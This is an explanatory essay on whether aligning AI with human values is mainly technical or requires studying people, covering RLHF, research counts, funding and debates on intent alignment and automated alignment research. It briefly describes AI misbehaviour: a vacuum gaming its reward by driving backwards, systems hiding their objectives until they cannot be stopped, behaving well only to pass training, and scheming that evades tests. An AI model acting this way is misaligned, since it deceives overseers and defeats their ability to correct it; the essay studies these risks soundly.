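# Is aligning AI with human values mainly a technical problem, or does it require understanding people?

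## What alignment is and what the two sides claim

AI alignment means making an AI system act as people want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes it as developing AI that operates according to our goals, "without unintended or harmful behaviours". Machines behaved in unintended ways long before chatbots. Quanta Magazine's December 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* gives the example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised hits on the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner avoided the penalty by driving backwards.

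One can read that story as showing either that the programmer failed to express what he wanted or that the training failed to pick up an aim any child would have understood. The dispute over alignment has a similar split. One camp holds that the hard part is technical, because nobody knows how to give a trained model an aim of any kind and be sure that it keeps to that aim in situations its training did not cover. The other camp holds that researchers have neglected people, whose values are hard to read, whose judgements train the models and whose habits the models change. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, states this second view in its title. A person can hold both views, but the camps disagree about which difficulty is larger, and therefore about what kind of research the field needs more of.

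### How an assistant learns from people

A chat assistant starts out as a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only this first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

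Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters to judge AI outputs. The raters first wrote good answers by hand. The model learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts, and so came to respond to prompts with answers.

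Then came the comparisons. On some 33,000 prompts the raters saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each a small record that somebody preferred one text to another. The researchers fitted a second model, the reward model, to these pairs. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The fitting rests on an assumption about how those numbers relate to choices:

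$$P(\text{rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance of being picked to about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the assistant wrote answers to prompts from a third set, of about 31,000, with no rater looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the assistant so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Leaving out a term that protects the model's older skills, the algorithm maximised the average of

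$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability before this step began. The subtracted term penalizes the assistant for drifting from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and an algorithm that optimizes hard enough against an approximation will find answers that score well but that people dislike. With the penalty in place, the method worked. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time.

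People other than the raters also shaped this procedure. OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which is at least partly a choice about values. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

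The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had to guess what the writer of each prompt had meant, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single rater to save money, so the data don't show whether another rater would have chosen differently. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claimed only to have matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in general.

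Training methods have changed since 2022. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI models now make many of the comparisons, so people make fewer for each model. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. But AI companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still write the principles that AI judges apply and supply the correct answers on the hardest material.

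### Three meanings of one word

InstructGPT's developers called a model aligned if it acted as its users intended. Other researchers use the word to mean quite different things, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three of these meanings in *Position*.

| Sense | What must match | The standard | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that one can measure on a given task | What the developers intend | An assistant invents facts in a summary |
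| Social judiciousness | AI systems in real use, with their surroundings | An outside standard of what is good for society | A recommender system wins clicks and feeds addiction |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very capable future system optimises for | Any target that does not lead to a takeover | A system hides its objective until nobody can stop it |

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on alignment in one sense can be a setback in another. Their leading example is hallucination, when an AI system states made-up facts. An assistant that hallucinates less benefits society by spreading less misinformation, but someone who fears an AI takeover may see a more competent system with no matching safeguard. The argument is conceptual, and they list as an open question how often reducing hallucination also improves the abilities a scheming system would need. Still, "alignment" does have more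 than one sense, and whether it is mainly a technical problem depends on which one is meant.

Task reliability seems mainly a technical problem. Developers can usually tell whether a summary is accurate, and the remaining work looks like engineering, except for qualities such as tact, which they can convey only through raters' choices. Social judiciousness requires studying people from the start. For example, a recommender system that maximises clicks does exactly what its designers asked. To call it misaligned, we have to know how it affects its users and have some view of what would be good for them.

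Avoiding an AI takeover is more of a technical problem. Almost nobody wants a takeover, as Jha and colleagues remark, so there is little to discover about human wishes on that point. The worry is that the objective a system has learned may not be the one its makers specified. Understanding people still matters here, because one of the classic reasons for the worry is that it is hard to capture what humans care about in any objective a powerful system might pursue.

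### Encoding values and choosing them

Another distinction applies to all three senses. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides value alignment into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in an AI so that it reliably does what it ought to, and the normative question is which values or principles, if any, to encode.

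Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can finish the technical part first and load in the values later. The choice of method may narrow the choice of values before anyone has discussed them. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains an agent to maximise a running total of reward. That suits moral theories based on maximising something, especially utilitarianism. It suits rights less well, because a right rules out certain acts however much everyone else would gain, and it may be hard to guarantee such restraint in a system trained only to increase a total. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds a more practical reason for doubt. Data about instructions, preferences or societal values differ in cost and reliability, so the target affects which techniques are feasible.

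Part of Gabriel's argument is out of date. He thought that moral theories built on weighing reasons would demand more than most artificial agents of 2020 could manage, but Anthropic, for example, now trains its Claude models on a written list of principles in plain English. His point about maximising still holds because reinforcement learning remains in use, and so does his point about data. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing principles by having AI infer values from what people do, but someone must still decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to exclude, say, sociopaths. The people who remain may also be wrong, and a record of how people behave cannot by itself establish how an AI should behave.

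"Understanding people" therefore covers two jobs. One is finding out what people want and how they judge, which is empirical work that experiments can help with. The other is deciding which of those wants an AI should serve, which is normative work that experiments can inform but not settle. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, accepts the split between technical and normative as a convenient way to narrow a paper's scope, but warns that it hides how the two sides interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) rejects the either/or choice. It borrows the principal-agent framework, which economists use to study what goes wrong when one party acts on another's behalf.

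### The case for studying people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made the empirical case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They start from the idea behind RLHF. Human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers ask people many questions, fit a model to the answers and train the AI to score well according to that model. This requires a satisfactory definition of human values, data that fit the definition, and algorithms that can learn from the data and generalise. Only the algorithms are a computer science problem. If people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning.

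People do not always answer questions about their values reliably and accurately. They have biases, and they tend to give quick reactions to quick questions. They lack knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thinking than anyone can do in one sitting. Wording also matters, and people may give a better answer when asked to choose between A and B in light of an argument than when asked without one. Irving and Askell want to capture the answer a person would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They admit it is unclear whether such a state exists for real humans.

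Irving and Askell's remedy was to run experiments without waiting for better AI. They most wanted to test debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers before a human judge. No AI in 2019 could do that in ordinary language, so they proposed having people play the AIs, one honest and one lying, to see whether the judge could tell them apart.

Irving and Askell had already tried debate informally. In one game the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. Honest debaters won most of the time. Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could expose the liar by demanding many details quickly, which catches humans but might not catch machines. In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the question and so believed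 the liar. They then ran a second debate in which judges could ask questions along the way, and every judge picked the honest side. These are anecdotes, as Irving and Askell acknowledge, but they illustrate how a scheme can fail in a way that no improvement in machine learning would fix.

Irving and Askell's argument shows that wherever human answers guide training, errors in those answers affect it too. It doesn't show that these errors outweigh the ones on the machine's side, which they deliberately left to other papers. Human stand-ins for the models are also less necessary now that language models can argue fluently in ordinary language. But Irving and Askell wrote that "The algorithms may change; humans will not," and the human judge they expected to last is still part of the design.

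The paper's title is also better known than its specific request. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it planned to hire social scientists full time, and named fields from economics to political science as relevant. In July 2022 Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, told social scientists who hoped to work on AI safety that the real opening was much smaller. Gates guessed that there were no more than two suitable jobs a year, for researchers at about doctoral level who had run many experiments on people, could program and could work alongside machine learning teams. These requirements would have ruled out an anthropologist or a sociologist. The paper's 2019 argument supports careful experiments on human judgement, but broader claims for social science in alignment need separate arguments.

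### Five questions about people and one about models

The human side of the dispute breaks down into five questions, and evidence on one of them often says nothing about the rest.

1. Which values should an AI serve? A user's instructions, intentions, preferences and long-term interests can all point different ways, most obviously when someone asks for help with a plan that will hurt them.
2. Whose values should count? Ouyang and colleagues name the company that trains the model, its customers, the customers' own users and the wider public, and add that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once.
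3. How can developers read those values from what people say and do? A reward model squeezes everything a rater cares about into one number. Lambert points out that the way a screen presents two options can change which one people choose, and that measured preferences need not be consistent with each other.
4. How well can people judge AI work? A rater who cannot spot an error in a proof or a program may reward it.
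5. How does AI change people? An assistant that shifts its users' tastes or beliefs also shifts the evidence about what they want. The same may hold for raters, and Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether hours of labelling alter a rater's own preferences.

The first two are mostly normative, and the other three are empirical. Irving and Askell's programme mainly concerns reading values and judging AI work.

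Even if somebody had answered all five questions, developers would still have to get a model to hold the chosen aim, which is the technical question. Training acts on what a model does, and more than one aim can produce the same behaviour on the training examples, so a model might pursue an unintended aim that happened to earn the same reward. More training on visible behaviour does not always help. Jha and colleagues cite the concern that training a model to keep objectionable material out of its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intent while the bad behaviour continues.

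### A two-part test

Two hypothetical questions help to sort failures of alignment into technical failures and failures to understand people. First, would the failure disappear if developers knew perfectly what people want but had only today's training methods? Second, would it disappear if developers could make a model learn exactly the aim expressed in their data and instructions, but understood people no better than they do now?

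When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and went through the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters may have rewarded hedging, and the model then learned the habit through the reward model. If so, the fault was on the human side. Perfect knowledge of what people want would have prevented the failure, because the instructions would have asked for a straight answer, while a perfectly controlled model would still have hedged as it was taught.

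The other mistake came when someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT accepted the premise and offered several theories, which is a bad answer by anyone's values. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the mistake to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, from which the model had failed to generalise. This fault is technical, because perfect control of the model would have fixed it even without any better knowledge of what people want. Yet they expected the same remedy to work for both mistakes, which was to have people search for prompts that trip the model up. The test identifies what caused a failure, but the easiest fix may still come from the other side.

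Some failures would remain even if developers knew exactly what people wanted and had perfect control over the AI. If two groups want incompatible things from the same assistant, developers could see the conflict and enforce whichever answer they chose, but the losing group would still have its complaint. The developers would still need a fair way to decide, which Gabriel regards as the central challenge for theorists of alignment.

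The test also depends on what "control" includes. Suppose developers could instil the aim "find out what this person wants, and do that". The model itself would then do the studying, and the pumpkin answer would count as a technical failure. Proponents of intent alignment hope for roughly this kind of control. They want an AI that tries to do what its user or developer wants without needing a full theory of human values. The test uses the narrower meaning because the wider one assumes that an AI can work out what people want, which is part of what the two camps disagree about.

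## How far alignment research has studied people

If alignment researchers neglect people, the neglect should show up in what they publish and what funders pay for. Several teams have counted the publications. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has the count most relevant to values, a review of 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers take human values to be.

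### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart and colleagues began with four heavily cited papers: a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, two Anthropic papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and ranked them by citation count. They cut the sample to 94, partly by dropping papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and partly for lack of time. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. The main results are below, with how often the annotators agreed.

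| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Names no group whose values the AI should follow | 91% | 80% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Describes values without their social setting | 66% | 53% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

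Utility maximisation here means treating people as if they ranked every outcome on a single scale, and training the AI to score as high on that scale as it can. The 87% figure largely reflects how the sample was chosen. RLHF trains a model to maximise a score, so a paper that builds on the four starting papers will usually count as utility maximisation, and Smart and colleagues say the result did not surprise them. The 82% figure has much the same explanation, since RLHF learns from choices between answers.

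The starting papers are a weaker explanation for why 79% of the sample left values undefined and 91% named no group. Researchers who use RLHF can still say what values are and whose they are, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they named their raters and themselves. Papers in which values were a side issue had also already been excluded from the sample.

Some authors leave values undefined on purpose, though. A 2023 OpenAI paper on whether weak supervisors can train stronger models, which Smart and colleagues quote, contains the line "No need to solve human values". The researchers assumed that they could align an AI that does research well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophical questions. They may be wrong, but theirs is a considered position, and it appears as an omission in a count of definitions.

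The annotators' disagreements matter more for some rows than for others. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rows of their agreement table average about 70%. The annotators agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.13 for that question, so the 53% is almost no evidence. Kappa was 0.22 for whether a paper defines values, which is also weak, although kappa tends to be low when most of the answers are the same.

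Smart and colleagues report two figures that cannot both be right: 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of people who rated outputs, and 77% of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers are the remaining 23%, about 126 papers used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The figures would fit if 29 were a count of annotators' answers, with two per paper, but that is a guess, and neither figure is safe to cite until someone resolves the discrepancy. Papers that gave a number usually reported fewer than 100 raters.

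The sample also stops in 2024, and a different starting point might have given different results. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* is a partial check, because it found papers by searching and then following up bibliographies. It coded 172 papers at least in part, and 85 in full. It too found that the field consists largely of techniques and of proposals for how to think about the problem.

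### Research on people under other names

Much research on people and AI appears in venues that neither review was likely to cover. For *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) searched leading venues in machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. They started with 34,213 publications, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024, and kept 411, which a team of 13 researchers coded.

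Shen and colleagues sort this work into two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" is alignment in the usual sense, and covers which values people want in an AI, how they express them and how developers build them in. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people adapt to AI, including how they learn to understand and criticise AI systems, and how individuals and societies change their behaviour once they have such systems.

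Two of their examples show what the second direction adds. In one study, developers had considered certain explanations of an AI's output effective, but the explanations did not help people find the AI's errors. In another, writers who worked with an AI assistant changed how they wrote and how they saw their own writing, which created new requirements for the next assistant. Both studies examine people and bear on whether an AI does what people want, but a search that starts from RLHF papers would probably miss them.

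The size of the gap depends on how broadly one defines the field. Shen and colleagues defined it broadly and still found gaps. They concluded that research largely overlooks long-term interaction and how values change through it. They also compared the papers they reviewed with a list of 69 human values, adapted from a standard psychological theory, and found none that examined loyalty, family security or protecting the environment. One cannot infer from their review what share of alignment research studies people, because they selected the 411 papers for relevance to a broad idea of alignment they were proposing.

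### Safety papers by topic and method

AI safety is a wider field than alignment and includes most technical alignment work. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. It identified 2,182 papers on the safety of highly capable systems and 4,226 on AI ethics. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

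About 1.1% of the safety papers (some 24) used studies of people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. Almost 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and under 1% drew on deployed systems. The largest topics were interpretability, the study of models' inner workings (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking models to provoke bad behaviour (422); and alignment training (398).

Another 113 papers dealt with scalable oversight, whose purpose is to help people judge AI work. Even if all of the roughly 24 human studies had been about oversight, nearly four in five oversight papers would not have included one.

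Silva and Oduro's definitions widen the gap between safety and ethics, because they classed research on harm to people and groups as ethics, and such research is more likely to involve participants. They also included no HCI conferences, and their classifier used only abstracts, so it would miss any human study an abstract didn't mention. All of these choices lower the 1.1% figure for safety. But for safety to match ethics, the classifier would have had to miss nine human studies for every one it found, and most ethics papers don't include a human study either.

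In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category was "enhancing human feedback", with 31 papers (39%). Interpretability came second with 24%, and no other topic passed 13%.

The 31 papers are not a strong answer to the charge of neglect, because their category is not limited to research about people. It includes methods in which an AI judges outputs against written principles, so that developers need less human judgement, and experiments in which a weaker language model stands in for the human supervisor. Delaney and colleagues were mapping safety approaches, and their categories do not separate papers with human participants from those without. Their figures do show that the three companies regard the limits of human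 feedback as a central problem, though the figures leave out anything the companies did not publish.

Researchers paid much less attention to what AI does to its users. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. There were about 5,100 papers after dividing credit for joint work. Six company papers and 16 university papers matched their keywords for behavioural topics, such as sycophancy, persuasion and addictive design.

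The search was crude. One of its keywords, "reward hacking", usually refers to a model exploiting flaws in its training signal, and the search would have missed a study of emotional dependence that didn't use any of the listed words. The result is also becoming outdated. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, note a recent rise in research with human participants, including large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy from 2025 and 2026. The 22 papers suggest how little research there was before early 2025, but they are weaker evidence of how much there is now.

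### Where the grants go

Grant figures give only limited evidence of how far alignment research has studied people. The largest recent programme with public numbers is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and philanthropic donors. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time it announced its first 60 grants. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

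UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and says the winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It gives no breakdown by field, so readers cannot tell from it what share of the winners work in cognitive science. It describes three projects in detail: an AI system whose reasoning should be easier to inspect, an economic theory of rules and incentives for AI, and a more predictable training algorithm. None of the three descriptions mentions experiments on people.

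The fund is open to such experiments. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* describes a separate research area on the errors of human supervisors, and one of the seven advisers AISI lists is a professor of psychology. But the two goals in AISI's *Our priority research areas* are to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that do not attempt them. A study of people therefore qualifies when it helps to control or design a model.

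A separate British programme funds work on AI in society. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The grants are for protecting infrastructure and institutions such as hospitals and financial markets. This, too, is a different subject from what people value or how well they judge.

### Using people's judgements and studying them

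Alignment researchers can reasonably reply to all these counts that their field relies on human data, including the raters' choices behind RLHF and the efforts of people who attack models to find their weaknesses. The field puts so much effort into collecting human judgements that it can hardly have overlooked people.

Bo and colleagues write that RLHF treats the human as "a training signal instead of the subject of research". A recorded choice shows which answer a rater picked, but not whether they would pick it again next week. To learn how much these choices depend on the rater, the day or the wording, a researcher has to vary those factors and measure what changes.

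Using people's judgements can overlap with studying them. Ouyang and colleagues report figures on their raters that amount to a small study of people inside an engineering paper. But they used a single rater for most comparisons, which was sensible for training a model but a poor way to learn about raters.

Bo and colleagues also surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17, to find out why researchers don't do more of this work. In each of the three main groups (technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers), respondents rated research with human participants as more useful than how often they use it would suggest. Technical researchers favoured such methods less than sociotechnical researchers, and collaborated less across disciplines. The survey probably overstates researchers' enthusiasm for these methods, because most respondents came through a conference that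 mixes safety and ethics, and all volunteered.

The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time 2.6 on average and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on their careers and publications scored about 1. One interviewee lost the grant for a planned $300,000 neuroscience study of people working with AI. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Some described advisers who opposed work with human subjects, and one theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss human studies as "woman" research.

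Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who has worked in HCI, had given a related explanation in a May 2024 blog post. Machine learning researchers face questions about people, such as how to design a comparison task or how much information to expect from one rater. Hullman thought they could probably answer these without help from HCI, and often more efficiently.

Hullman thought HCI could add the habit of finding out what different groups need before deciding what to build. Hullman compared this to hiring a statistician to fix an analysis and hearing that the data collection has to start again. Following the advice could mean rethinking, from the ground up, models that deal with people, and the average machine learning researcher has little incentive to invite that. Collaboration across fields is also slow compared with the pace of machine learning. Hullman put much of the burden on HCI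 researchers, who would have to learn machine learning well enough to show that their methods improve it.

This is one person's judgement, but it fits the survey, in which time was the worst obstacle. It also suggests why laboratories can so easily collect human data without studying the people who supply it. A laboratory needs comparisons to train its next model, so it buys them. Studying why raters chose as they did takes longer, and may show that the comparisons were the wrong thing to collect.

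Alignment researchers collect human judgements in bulk, so they don't ignore people, but they seldom investigate how people arrive at those judgements and often don't say whose values they have in mind. Much of what is known about people and AI comes from neighbouring fields. Paper counts can't settle whether this is a mistake, because they measure how much attention a subject gets, not how much it deserves. If human error in training data were small or easy to correct, 1% of safety papers might be enough.

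## Arguments about where the difficulty lies

Whether alignment research needs more studies of people depends on which part of the problem is hard. The two camps have argued about this mostly from first principles, so their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

One argument for the technical view starts from the gap between knowing a value and acting on it.

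1. An AI can know what people value without pursuing it.
2. A very capable AI will learn what people value in any case, because predicting the world includes predicting people.
3. The scarce part is therefore getting the AI to pursue those values, and research on people does little to help with that.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of an AI takeover, have defended versions of this argument for years. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that draws a comparison with humans, who have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Barnett also quotes MIRI's Nate Soares, who thinks most of the problem lies in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and much less in choosing where to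 point it.

Barnett agrees that knowing human values is different from caring about them, but thinks MIRI's researchers had also worried about an intermediate problem, which they called value identification. This means specifying a function that scores how good any outcome is, accurately enough for a machine to optimise it safely. An AI that privately understands human values doesn't supply such a function, because it might lie about them or stay silent. Soares illustrated the worry in 2017 with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because the order left out everything else Mickey cared about.

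By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, even if they had typed something slightly different. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good, get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement, and use them as the missing function. This would mean that one part of the problem was easier than MIRI had expected, though it would not make any AI care about the function.

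Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements well. He argued that getting values into an AI's model of the world is easy but getting them into its preferences is hard, and he compared progress on the easy part to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In his view, the complexity of human values still matters because complicated values are harder to get into an AI's preferences than simple ones.

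MIRI's defenders expect an AI's preferences to be harder to get right than its beliefs, because false beliefs lead to bad predictions. Training will push an AI that misunderstands people to predict them better, but an AI that is indifferent to people can be just as good at astrophysics as one that cares about them. Critics point out that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise cruelty as consistently as error. That works for conduct that developers can see and judge, but not for an AI that behaves well only to get through training.

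Giving a model better knowledge of people may not make it much easier to align. As a model's understanding of the world improves, human welfare becomes easier to specify within that understanding, but so does every other goal. Alignment depends on whether training produces the intended goal more readily than its rivals.

Barnett and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons from GPT-4, but both accept that an AI can supply an ordinary person's judgement. On the question of preventing an AI takeover, this counts against the view that alignment requires understanding people, and Barnett thinks it would be unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement for avoiding catastrophe. It counts much less against that view when the question is what is good for society. A model asked whether a policy is good may give one answer where people would give several, and that answer comes partly from the raters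 who helped train the model.

### Settling for obedience

Developers might avoid many questions about values by building an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, which is how Paul Christiano defines alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. If the assistant buys apples because they believe their employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano still calls this behaviour aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. A good assistant would also consider whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

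On the technical view, an AI that tries to help people will work to find out what they want. Any mistakes it makes about their wishes come from a lack of knowledge, and should become less common as it becomes more capable. The urgent research is therefore on getting the AI to try to help. Christiano set the remaining problems aside because he thought many of them were much less urgent and likely to require totally different techniques.

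Christiano also conceded that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human operator, is even more problematic than "trying", and that turning it into something that could guide an AI is part of the alignment problem. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) says an intention could be, among other things, an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Unless developers choose one of these beforehand, they can later describe almost any harmful result as unintended. Intent alignment therefore still requires some theory of values, though less than a full moral code does.

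Obedience to human control seems to require even less understanding of people. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the company's models from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern across the industry. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

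A rule that an AI must accept shutdown avoids most disputes over values, because people with very different values can still agree on whether a machine has stopped. But the rule protects people only if someone notices a reason to shut the AI down. Developers who want an AI to be obedient must also decide which orders it should refuse. Under rules that put human control first, an AI needs to know less about what people value, but more depends on people's judgement of what the AI is doing.

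### Leaving the remaining research to AI

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that contains the line "No need to solve human values", offers a third reason to postpone the human questions. It proposes aligning the first model that can do machine learning and alignment research by itself, then using that model to align more capable ones. The plan assumes that a moderately superhuman model will be able to do this research, and that developers can make it safe enough by drawing out abilities it already has, such as telling true statements from false ones. If both assumptions hold, developers can leave the philosophical questions until later.

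Burns and colleagues don't claim that their assumptions are valid by default, and say that researchers should test them. They also assume that the model will have a concept such as honesty, and will extend it to new cases in ways we would endorse if we understood everything the model understands. This assumption depends on a standard close to the idealised human judgement that Irving and Askell wanted to capture, and they need some reason to expect the model's concept to match it.

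The plan also doesn't assume that people are good supervisors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author, had argued in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that current techniques rely on human supervision and that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. The researchers hoped that a strong model would generalise correctly from weak supervision instead of copying its faults. *Weak-to-strong generalization*, an OpenAI web page about the work, warns that future models may imitate human errors more easily than the strong models in the experiments imitated the errors of weaker models. Jan Leike, another co-author, accepted in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the automated researcher might still fail to align a superintelligence.

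Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the most detailed answer in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They grant that the AIs doing the research are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), but argue that automating alignment research could still lead everyone to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy research tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have results that experts can check and agree on. Fuzzy tasks have no clear standard of success, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. It gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether despite the lack of evidence for it.

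They argue that alignment research is full of such tasks. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to powerful AI. Later experiments usually expose a bad judgement in physics, but a mistake in alignment might not be noticed until a misaligned system has been released.

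Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes could be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors would also be unfamiliar to reviewers. For example, an AI might put its test for scheming in a file named `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers would also have more work to check and less time for each piece, and they might not be able to follow some arguments.

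Separate pieces of research can also fail together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming, which all depend on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, and that each reassuring result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. After $n$ independent results,

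$$P(\text{scheming})=\frac{1}{1+2^{n}}$$

Ten independent results lower the probability to about 0.1%, but if the ten papers overlap so much that they amount to one result, it is still 33%. Treating them as independent in that case would make the overall assessment badly wrong, even if every paper were sound.

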